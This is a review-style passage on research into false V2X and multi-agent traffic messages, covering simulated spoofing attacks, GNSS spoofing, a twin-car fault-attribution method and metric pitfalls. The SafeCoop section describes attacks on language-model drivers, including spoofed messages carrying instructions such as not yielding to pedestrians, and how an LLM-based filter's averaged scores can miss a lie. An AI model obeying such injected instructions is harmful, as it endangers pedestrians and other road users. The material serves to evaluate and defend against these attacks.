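In Europe, a V2X car regularly broadcasts its position, speed and heading in a cooperative awareness message. It can also send a list of objects that its sensors have detected, or a warning about a hazard such as hard braking. North American cars use a similar format, the basic safety message. These messages have fixed fields, unlike the codes that cars invent in the traffic-junction benchmark, so a malicious car can put a false number in the speed field without having to learn what the numbers mean to other cars.

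A digital signature doesn't prevent false messages. The sender's computer calculates the signature from the message with a secret key, and receivers check it with a matching public key. The check fails if someone alters the message on the way or signs it with the wrong key. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* that the check verifies where a message came from and that it is intact, but not that its contents are true.

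A car may send a false message without detecting the error. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026) used a cheap programmable radio to imitate GPS satellites and attack a commercial on-board unit, the device that sends a car's V2X messages. They report that the attack degraded the service and went undetected. A signature from that unit would only confirm which car had sent the wrong position. The car's journeys were simulated through the fake signals, so the experiment tested real radio equipment but not a car's driving.

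### From a false speed to a collision

Gaber and colleagues built a system that can trace a crash back to a message. It links two simulators, SUMO for the traffic and ns-3 for the radio network, and works as follows:

1. SUMO supplies each vehicle's true position and motion for its next message. If the vehicle is malicious, an attack program changes the message or holds it back.
2. ns-3 simulates the radio signal and works out which vehicles receive the message.
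3. Three safety applications in the receiving car use the message. One follows the car ahead, one responds to emergency braking, and one looks for conflicts at intersections. Each can request a new speed.
4. If several applications make requests, the emergency-braking one has priority, followed by the intersection one.
5. SUMO applies the chosen speed, and the car's new motion goes into its own next message.

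A message's send and receive records share an identifier, so the researchers can compare what a car reported with what it was actually doing, then trace the report to the speed command and movement that followed.

The study's 76 attack profiles each define one kind of false or disruptive message. In some, the attacker reports a false speed. In others, it repeats old data or invents a "ghost" vehicle that isn't on the road. In each run, 1,870 vehicles entered a simulated road network over 50 minutes. Of these, 374 were malicious, and 150 honest ones obeyed speed commands from their safety applications.

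In one case, a stationary malicious car reported a speed of 46.19 metres per second (166 km/h). The car behind was moving at 0.57 metres per second. Its car-following application treated the car ahead as pulling away and requested a speed of 18 metres per second (65 km/h). Two seconds later, the car hit the stationary one at 6.57 metres per second (about 24 km/h). If it accelerated steadily, it travelled about 7 metres in those two seconds.

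SUMO normally limits a car's speed so that it can stop behind the vehicle in front, but the researchers switched this check off whenever a command was active. A real car with a working radar would probably have braked. The false message was also crude, because if the malicious car reported its true position, two messages sent a second apart would have given a speed of 166 km/h but the same position. The simulated cars had no detector for this contradiction.

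### Why the collision totals are hard to read

Gaber and colleagues grouped the profiles into nine suites and ran each suite once. They also did one run without attacks and one that combined all nine suites. The table gives the number of cars that received speed commands based on attacked messages. A collision counts as linked if at least one of the cars was obeying such a command at the time, but this doesn't prove that the command caused the collision.

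| What the malicious cars falsified | Messages they sent | Cars given commands | Collisions | Linked collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Position | 118,718 | 11 | 74 | 1 |
| Speed | 117,599 | 46 | 105 | 17 |
| Acceleration | 116,840 | 52 | 62 | 3 |
| Heading and turning | 117,429 | 34 | 75 | 0 |
| Vehicle size | 118,295 | 49 | 66 | 0 |
| Age of the data (replay) | 117,784 | 58 | 61 | 0 |
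| Message rate (flooding) | 234,637 | 69 | 65 | 0 |
| Identity, including ghost vehicles | 157,145 | 48 | 76 | 7 |
| Data aimed at specific safety applications | 119,070 | 20 | 60 | 1 |
| All of these combined | 126,555 | 42 | 66 | 7 |

False speeds raised the total by 59 per cent, from 66 to 105. Flooding produced about twice as many messages as most other attacks and influenced more cars than any of them, but the total with flooding was 65. None of the 69 affected cars collided while obeying a command based on an attacked message. Standen and colleagues similarly found that many changed actions on the grid did no harm.

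Most of the other differences are too small to mean much. If collisions were independent, a total of 66 would typically vary by about 8 between runs. Only the increase for false speeds is clearly larger than that. Falsified headings came with nine extra collisions, none of them linked, while the attacks on specific safety applications came with six fewer. The total can shift in either direction because one car that brakes early can change when every car behind it reaches the next junction. The published counts don't separate crashes at junctions from rear-end collisions.

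In the run without any attack, the 150 cars also followed commands from their applications, with the safe-speed check off during those commands. Some of the 66 collisions in that run may therefore have happened because cars followed true messages.

The combined attack matched that total, even though seven of its collisions were linked to attacked messages. One reason may be that fewer cars falsified their speeds. All 374 malicious cars did so in the speed run, but only about 34 did in the combined run if its attackers were spread evenly over the 76 profiles, because just seven profiles concern speed. The combined attack did increase the number of close calls, in which two cars came within 1.5 seconds of colliding, from 794 without an attack to 859.

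A false message can also affect cars that never act on it. In the combined run, a stationary malicious car reported that it was accelerating. An honest car used this report and began to move, then truthfully broadcast its new motion. About a second after the false report, another honest car received this true message and accelerated from rest. A detector in that car would have found nothing false in the message it received.

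### Why junctions differ from a line of cars

A single wrong decision can cause a crash at a blind crossing, but the traced crash happened between two cars in a line, where an error often has time to grow or fade. Li, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, simulated six attacks on ten cars following each other round a ring road. One attack, which made a car respond to a distant vehicle instead of the one directly ahead, caused a collision in every scenario. Two others, which delayed a car's data or fixed its speed, caused collisions only when they targeted neighbouring cars. The remaining three caused none.

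### Would the car have crashed anyway?

A car may receive a false message and then crash for another reason. To check for this, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LAST-V2X*, compare two cars in CARLA, a driving simulator with three-dimensional towns and realistic vehicle motion. The test car acts on the messages it receives, while an invisible twin drives the same route with the same controller but gets true information. They attribute a safety violation to communication only if the test car breaks the safety rule and the twin does not.

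Of 112 scenes, 60 included at least one decision based on wrong information, but the test car failed while its matched comparison car stayed safe in only one of them. An alarm for every wrong belief would have been a false alarm in the other 59.

Wu and colleagues inject faults rather than model a deliberate attacker, but some of their faults have the same effect as a lie. For example, a message can report a wrong position, or a traffic light's broadcast can freeze on an old signal. Their cars follow fixed rules, including a limit on how old data may be. The limit is 0.5 seconds for the application that warns of crossing traffic. If messages arrive every 0.1 seconds with a delay of 0.02 seconds, the data exceed that limit once five messages in a row are lost, and the car can switch to a safer fallback. A wrong position with a current timestamp is within the age limit, so it does not trigger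 the fallback.

Of 50 scenarios with communication faults, only 7 led to a failure that the twin avoided. Most late or missing messages did no harm, but wrong messages that looked current were more likely to change how the car drove.

Timing also mattered in these tests. In one scenario, the traffic-light message froze after the car had already decided to stop, and the freeze had no effect. A language model then rewrote the test so that the message was frozen when the car made its decision, and the car entered the junction on red while its twin stopped. Such rewriting, together with a search program that varied timing, speed and distance, raised the number of failures from 7 to 32.

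The program kept adjusting the scenarios until they failed or its budget ran out, so 32 in 50 is not the rate at which communication faults cause failures. The search also ran on a simplified simulator instead of CARLA. But when it found a failure, it typically needed 8 attempts and never more than 27. An attacker with a good simulator might find a dangerous moment just as quickly.

Wu and colleagues also timed two cars to meet at a crossing and ran the encounter ten times. When both could send and receive messages, the later car gave way every time, and the cars came no closer than 12.7 metres. With one or neither connected, the typical closest distance was 5.6 metres and the cars touched in 2 of 10 runs. Connecting only one car therefore had no benefit. If a false message only cancelled the benefit of communication, the cars would still miss each other in most runs.

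### Cars that describe the road in words

In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied cars that exchange sentences instead of fixed data fields. Each of their 32 CARLA scenarios has four connected cars, all driven by a language model that can also interpret images. A car's message describes the scene, nearby objects, the car's goal and what it intends to do, and includes its position, speed and heading. Messages reach other cars within 200 metres.

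A phrase like "a cyclist on the left" would mislead a car facing another way. The system therefore converts the phrase into an object, distance, angle and confidence level, recalculates these from the receiver's position, and writes a new sentence. This step doesn't check whether there is a cyclist.

The attacks fall into four groups:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connection disruption | Blocks part or all of a message | Two cars lose contact |
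| Relay or replay interference | Delays a true message or repeats an old one | A car's position from five seconds ago |
| Content spoofing | Changes or invents the contents | Every reported object moves 50 metres north and 30 metres west |
| Multi-connection forgery | Invents cars that support another attack | Several nonexistent cars report the same traffic jam |

Content spoofing can also add instructions, such as an order not to yield to pedestrians. A conventional V2X message has no field for such an order, but a language model may follow it.

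The defence uses another language model, GPT-4.1, to score each sender from 1 to 5. A higher score means more suspicion.

1. A "firewall" looks for harmful claims and malicious instructions, and keeps the highest score that any part of the message receives.
2. A perception check compares the translated description with the receiver's front camera image. It again keeps the highest score, and it allows for objects that one of the cars can't see.
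3. A consensus check compares the message with everyone else's messages, with the receiver's own message and with the sender's earlier ones, then averages the three scores.
4. The receiver averages the results of the three checks and ignores the sender if the average is above 2.5.

### Is attacked cooperation worse than driving alone?

The main measure is the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each mistake. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6, and hitting a fixed object by 0.65. A car that completes 80 per cent of its route and hits one other car therefore scores 48. The table gives average scores and the number of collisions per kilometre.

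| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Pedestrians hit | Vehicles hit | Fixed objects hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, no attack | 55.9 | 72.1% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| No cooperation | 34.7 | 55.7% | 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Connection disruption | 39.6 | 58.0% | 0.88 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Relay or replay | 42.3 | 58.1% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Content spoofing | 30.3 | 42.6% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
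| Spoofing with forged cars | 35.1 | 49.3% | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Relay or replay, with defence | 46.3 | 57.3% | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Content spoofing, with defence | 51.3 | 62.5% | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Spoofing with forged cars, with defence | 52.6 | 65.3% | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

Only content spoofing gave cooperating cars a lower driving score than cars driving alone, 30.3 compared with 34.7. The cars that received spoofed messages still hit fewer pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects per kilometre than cars driving alone, but they scored lower because they completed less of their routes. Some may have stopped for dangers that didn't exist, since the spoofed messages included invented emergencies that called for hard braking. Gao and colleagues don't break down the reasons for the incomplete routes.

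Connection disruption had the opposite effect. Cars with disrupted connections had a higher driving score than cars driving alone, but hit more pedestrians and vehicles per kilometre. In this experiment, missing messages were associated with more crashes than false ones.

That seems to contradict the results of Wu and colleagues, whose cars mostly coped with missing messages. Those cars have a fixed limit on the age of data and a fallback for when messages stop. Gao and colleagues describe no comparable rule for the language-model drivers, which may have driven on as if no message meant a clear road. Testing the same drivers with an explicit warning that a message was missing would show whether this explains the difference.

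Another weakness of the comparison with driving alone is that a longer input may raise the driving score even when it contains no useful information. When Gao and colleagues gave cars without cooperation 4,096 characters of meaningless dots in place of messages, the score rose from 34.7 to 40.0. They suggest that a longer input gives the model more computation before it acts. Adding forged cars to content spoofing also raised the score, from 30.3 to 35.1 with three cars and 37.8 with ten, though it fell to 35.5 with twenty.

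If 40.0 is the fairer score for driving alone, the benefit of true messages shrinks from 21 points to 16. Scores under connection disruption and both kinds of spoofing are then lower than for driving alone, though by less than half a point for connection disruption. The results don't show how much scores varied between runs, so chance could explain differences of a few points, including the original gap between content spoofing and no cooperation.

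### How much the SafeCoop defence recovers

The defence recovered about four-fifths of the driving score lost to content spoofing, with or without forged cars, but only 29 per cent of the loss from relay and replay attacks. The paper's headline improvement of 69 per cent is the relative increase from 30.3 to 51.3, a rise of 21 points.

Connection disruption led to the most collisions per kilometre of any attack, but Gao and colleagues did not include it when they tested the defence in driving. The defence filters messages that have arrived, so it can't restore those that an attacker has blocked. The driving results also include no run with the defence on and every message true, so the effect of false alarms on normal traffic is unknown.

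The F1 score measures detection accuracy and is high only if the defence catches most attackers and rarely flags honest cars. The defence scored 62 per cent for content spoofing, 67 per cent with forged cars, 51 per cent for connection disruption, and only 33 per cent for relay and replay attacks.

The defence usually flagged an attacker within the first two steps. Undetected attackers counted as taking 500 steps, so the averages of around 2 mean it flagged nearly all of them at some point. The moderate F1 scores must therefore come from flagging honest cars or from failing to flag the same attacker consistently.

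Repeated old messages are harder to catch because their contents were once true. With the firewall alone, the driving score under relay and replay attacks was 41.0, slightly worse than with no defence. Adding the other two checks raised it to 46.3. The defence may have succeeded against spoofing partly because some of the lies were blatant. An order to ignore pedestrians, for example, is much easier to recognise than a repeated old message. The attackers also didn't adapt their messages to get past the defence.

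The scoring rule can miss a false message that only the consensus check detects. Suppose car B tells car A that it is waiting at the blind crossing, but it is about to drive through. The firewall has nothing harmful to find in the claim, and A's camera can't see B. If both checks give a 1, even a 5 from the consensus check brings the average to only 2.33, below the threshold of 2.5. A would keep trusting B even if every other car contradicted it.

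The checks also take time. GPT-4.1 took 0.98 seconds, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest F1 score of the six models tested, took 0.74. No model took less than 0.73 seconds, while Gao and colleagues say real driving requires between 0.02 and 0.5. Newer models may be faster. The delay had no effect in these tests because CARLA waited for every model to answer before moving the cars. On a road, a car travelling at 36 km/h would cover almost 10 metres while GPT-4.1 checked the message, which would raise the stopping distance in the earlier blind-crossing example from 13 metres to 23.

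## What do the scores measure, and what do they leave out?

In the SafeCoop tests, cars that received spoofed messages had a driving score of 30.3, compared with 34.7 for cars that drove without cooperating. The first score means little without the second, but attack studies on the traffic junction often leave out the score for cars that don't cooperate. Readers then have to take it from other papers, where the cars, traffic and training may differ.

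### The missing comparison

When Xue and colleagues attacked TarMAC cars, the cars still succeeded in 87.2 per cent of episodes on the easy map and 88.75 per cent on the hard one. Das and colleagues had published scores of 84.9 and 74.1 per cent for cars trained without messages, on maps with the same layout and car limits. The attacked cars did better on both maps, which suggests that messages can still help when one car sends false ones. This is plausible because on a full hard map each receiver gets messages from 19 cars, 18 of which still send true ones.

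The margins of error can't be compared directly, because Das and colleagues give standard errors and Xue and colleagues give 95 per cent intervals. With five training runs, a 95 per cent interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on each side. The interval for cars without messages therefore runs from 73 to 97 per cent on the easy map and from 63 to 85 per cent on the hard one. The attacked cars' lead of 2.3 points on the easy map is about half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Their lead on the hard map is nearly 15 points, or about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

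A difference between the two set-ups could still explain it. With true messages, Xue and colleagues' TarMAC cars scored 94.9 per cent on the hard map, while Das and colleagues' scored 84.6 per cent with one round of messages per move and 97.1 per cent with two. The main text of Xue and colleagues' paper gives no arrival rate. Su and colleagues, who used a different training method, got 99.1 per cent on the hard map without any messages, ten points better than the attacked cars.

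*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* has the same gap. Under the learned attack, T2MAC cars scored 45.8 per cent, or 70.4 per cent after DMAC training. The test used ten cars, the most the medium map allows. Published scores for medium maps without messages include 3.4 per cent in heavy traffic and 79.2 per cent in light traffic. If the 3.4 per cent score applies here, messages help even the undefended cars a great deal while under attack, but if the 79.2 per cent score applies, both teams would do better without messages.

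A no-communication score from the same set-up would also show how common attacks must be before cars should stop listening. If a share q of episodes is attacked, communicating cars do better on average as long as

q < (clean − no-communication) / (clean − attacked)

With T2MAC's clean score of 91.7 per cent and a no-communication score of 79.2 per cent, messages would be worth using until 27 per cent of episodes (12.5/45.9) were attacked. With a no-communication score of 3.4 per cent, that limit is above 100 per cent, so messages would be worth using even if every episode were attacked.

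### From one car's risk to a whole episode

The success rate depends heavily on the number of cars. If each of 20 cars independently has a 1 per cent chance of colliding during an episode, the chance that none collides is 0.99²⁰, so about 82 per cent of episodes succeed.

| Each car's risk of a collision | Success with 5 cars | Success with 10 cars | Success with 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
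| 1% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |

Collisions aren't independent, since each one involves at least two cars. If the 20 cars collide only in pairs and each still has a 1 per cent risk, an episode has 0.1 collisions on average, and about 90 per cent of episodes succeed.

The simple formula can also be used to estimate the risk per car from a success rate. If the car limits stand in for the number of cars, attacked TarMAC's success rate of 87.2 per cent on the easy map implies a risk of about 2.7 per cent per car, and its 88.75 per cent on the hard map implies about 0.6 per cent. The risk per car is therefore more than four times as high on the easy map, although the success rates are nearly equal.

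Episode length also affects the success rate. If the risk of failure is the same at every step, a team that succeeds in 90 per cent of 40-step episodes would succeed in 95 per cent of 20-step episodes and 81 per cent of 80-step ones. Published junction tests have used all three lengths.

### What success, collisions and reward can each hide

The next table compares six invented episodes on the medium map. Each has ten cars and the usual penalties, every collision lasts one step, and a journey without waiting takes 14 steps.

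| What happens | Counts as a success? | Collisions | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every car crosses without waiting | yes | 0 | −10.5 |
| One collision, no waiting | no | 1 | −20.5 |
| Two collisions, no waiting | no | 2 | −30.5 |
| Eight collisions, no waiting | no | 8 | −90.5 |
| Every car waits ten extra steps | yes | 0 | −30.0 |
| No car moves for 40 steps | yes | 0 | −82.0 |

An attack that stops all traffic can get the same success rate as perfect driving. The success rate also counts an episode with one collision the same as an episode with eight. At their worst, the attacks by Standen and colleagues caused an average of 12 to 22 collisions per episode on the large map, and with averages that high, almost no episode would count as a success. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had the same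 problem in two of their four test environments. Every episode they recorded there met the built-in failure condition, so all the testing methods had the same failure rate, and they used total reward instead.

The average number of collisions per episode separates mild attacks from severe ones but doesn't show how the collisions are spread across episodes. An average of one could mean one collision in every episode, for a success rate of zero, or ten collisions in one episode out of ten, for a success rate of 90 per cent. Neither this average nor the success rate detects a traffic jam.

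A jam lowers the reward, but the reward combines waiting and crashing in one number. In the table, two collisions lower it by almost the same amount as ten extra steps of waiting for every car. Against RIAL cars on the small map, one of Standen and colleagues' attacks lowered the reward from −1.85 to −2.25 without measurably increasing collisions. The attack only slowed the cars down, which the success rate would not have shown.

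Xue and colleagues trained their attacker to lower the team's reward but report the result as a success rate, so the 87.2 and 88.75 per cent figures do not reflect any jams it caused. Jams could make an attack look helpful. CroMAC's cars succeeded in 46 per cent of episodes when their messages were randomly changed and 31 per cent when the messages were true. The cars may have braked more when the messages were changed, though the results also varied by up to 20 points between training runs.

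Average journey time can mislead when it leaves out the cars that never arrive. Suppose four cars cross in 14 steps each and six are still stuck when the episode ends. The average for the cars that finished is 14 steps, the same as on an empty road. Counting every car's steps until it exits or the episode ends, and reporting the share of cars that got through, would give a better measure.

None of these numbers shows what caused a failure. Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as one in which the agents' choices are incompatible although each agent does what it considers best, as when two cars at a crossing both expect the other to wait. They acknowledge that total reward can't distinguish this from one agent acting badly. Both kinds of failure happen without an attacker, so measuring how much of the failure is due to the attacker requires comparison with a matched run in which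 the messages are true, as with the twin car in LAST-V2X.

Averages over random traffic also give little weight to rare dangerous situations. Gross and colleagues search for those situations by comparing the agents' estimates of the team's total reward. Agents trained on a shared reward should have roughly similar estimates, so a situation is worth testing if one estimate is 100 and another is 20. In most of their tests, this method exposed more failures than choosing situations at random. But they compare estimates only at the start of an episode, and if a junction starts empty, there is nothing to compare until cars arrive.

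### Cars that crash and drive on

In the original task by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, a collision doesn't stop either car, which inflates the collision count. On the original hard map, about 16 cars enter during an episode on average (8 entries × 0.05 cars per step × 40 steps). If Standen and colleagues' large map has similar traffic, 22 collisions per episode means each car is in almost three on average, while a real car would usually be out of action after its first.

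The rule also leaves out much of the damage from a single collision. On a road, two wrecked cars can block a junction, and drivers behind them may have to brake hard. An attacker could cause all of that with one well-timed message, but the penalty in the grid is still 10 points.

The cars are also trained on these penalties. If ten cars have each been on the map for 30 steps, holding them for four more loses the team 13 points, so the team scores higher by accepting one collision than by making everyone wait. Cars trained on this reward may learn to force their way through a bad jam, and an attacker who creates the jam could exploit this. Leaving crashed cars in their cells for the rest of the episode would remove the incentive and show how far the effects of one false message spread.

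### What the grid leaves out

Many features of real traffic are missing from the grid. Some would make false messages more dangerous and others less.

| Missing feature | What happens in the grid | Likely effect on the measured harm |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | A car can stop dead in its cell | Too low, because a real car that sees the danger late can't stop in time |
| Message delay | Messages arrive at once or one step later | Too low, because an attacker can't exploit late messages or replay old ones |
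| Pedestrians and cyclists | Every road user is a car with a radio | Too low, because nobody depends entirely on being seen or reported by others |
| Unequal vehicles | All cars have the same size and speed | Uncertain, but a lorry needs more room to stop and does more damage |
| Traffic rules | There are no signals, stop signs or rights of way | Too high, because a car that must stop anyway has less use for a false "clear" |
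| Independent emergency brake | One network handles both sight and messages | Too high for cars in plain view, but not for cars hidden until the last moment |

The simulated cars are also more alike than real ones. In TarMAC, every car uses the same neural network with the same parameters, so an attacker that learns to mislead one car can mislead them all. Cars from different manufacturers would probably react differently to the same false message.

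Some of these omissions raise the collision rate and others lower it, so no single correction turns a collision rate on the grid into one for a road. But some of the missing features are easy to add. An experimenter could add an emergency brake by overriding "gas" whenever the next cell is visibly occupied, regardless of the messages. The remaining collisions would be those that onboard sensors can't prevent, such as when two cars enter an empty cell at the same moment.

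### Why simple tasks are still useful

It is easy to run many episodes on a grid. Measuring a success rate near 99 per cent to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 episodes. CommNet used 8.6 million in training alone, while SafeCoop had only 32 scenarios.

The grid also makes causes easier to find, because an experimenter can copy the simulation and change a single message. Nobody can copy a real junction this way, and a detailed driving simulator has many more parts that could have caused a difference in the results.

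The experimenter also controls exactly what each car sees. Sukhbaatar and colleagues showed how much the cars depend on messages by shrinking each car's view from nine cells to one and changing nothing else.

These strengths suit comparisons, such as whether averaging or learned weights give a lying vehicle more influence. They are less useful for judging whether a defence passes or fails. For example, voting among messages may do badly on the grid yet work well on a road where cars share sensor data.

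### What a convincing study would report

There seems to be no published standard for testing vehicles against false messages. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) offer broader guidance in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, based on 82,620 experiments with robot hands, drones, traffic control and power grids. They tested 13 kinds of disturbance to agents' observations, actions and environment, but not false messages, so applying their advice to the traffic junction takes some interpretation.

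A convincing junction study would report at least the following:

1. **Clean, attacked and no-communication scores on one version of the task.** Each team needs equally careful training. By adjusting only training settings, such as learning rates, Li and colleagues improved performance without disturbances by 53 per cent on average and robustness by 35 per cent. A defence can therefore look effective just because its designers tuned it more carefully than the team they compared it with.

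2. **An adaptive attack against every defended team.** The study should also state at what point training stopped. Li and colleagues found that robustness could keep changing after performance without disturbances had levelled off, and they recommend saving the version that does best on both. Anyone who follows that advice should use a different attack for the final test, or the chosen version will have an unfair advantage.

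3. **Several numbers of attackers.** The share of malicious cars matters as well as their number. Li and colleagues recommend testing disturbances to one agent and to all agents, because robustness to one didn't reliably carry over to the other. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2025)* makes a related criticism of earlier defences, which often prepared for attacks on one agent at a time and remained vulnerable when several were attacked together. Xue and colleagues did try two malicious agents in StarCraft teams of four, and the attackers needed less training to do damage.

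4. **Success rate, collisions per episode and waiting time.** The waiting time should include cars that never finish.

5. **The uncertainty over repeated training.** The study has to say which margin it uses. If the results of five runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 4.5 and the 95 per cent interval is about 12.4 on each side, so the same data can appear as ±10, ±4.5 or ±12.4. Listing each run's score is better still, because an average of 67 per cent may come from two teams that learned the task and one that didn't.

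The table checks three of the main attack studies against this list.

| Reported for the junction | Xue and colleagues | Standen and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and attacked scores | yes | yes | yes |
| No-communication score | no | no | no |
| Attack retrained against the defence | only while training R-MACRL | no defence tested | unclear |
| Several numbers of attackers | one and two, but success rates only for one | no, one victim at a time | not stated in the main text |
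| Collisions per episode | no | yes | no |
| Waiting time | no | only as part of the reward | no |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals over five runs | significance tests, no margins | none |

Ma and colleagues report a "win rate", defined as the share of completed tasks. They describe the goal at the junction as passing through without a collision, but don't say whether a car still waiting at the end counts as a failure. If it doesn't, their scores under attack might not reflect a traffic jam either.

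Li and colleagues would add a test of recovery. They start a new episode from the situation a disturbance has produced, but without the disturbance, and measure how well the agents do. At the junction, an experimenter could send false messages for ten steps, stop, and measure how long the queues take to clear. Under the original rules, the test would cover only jams, because cars keep driving normally after a crash.
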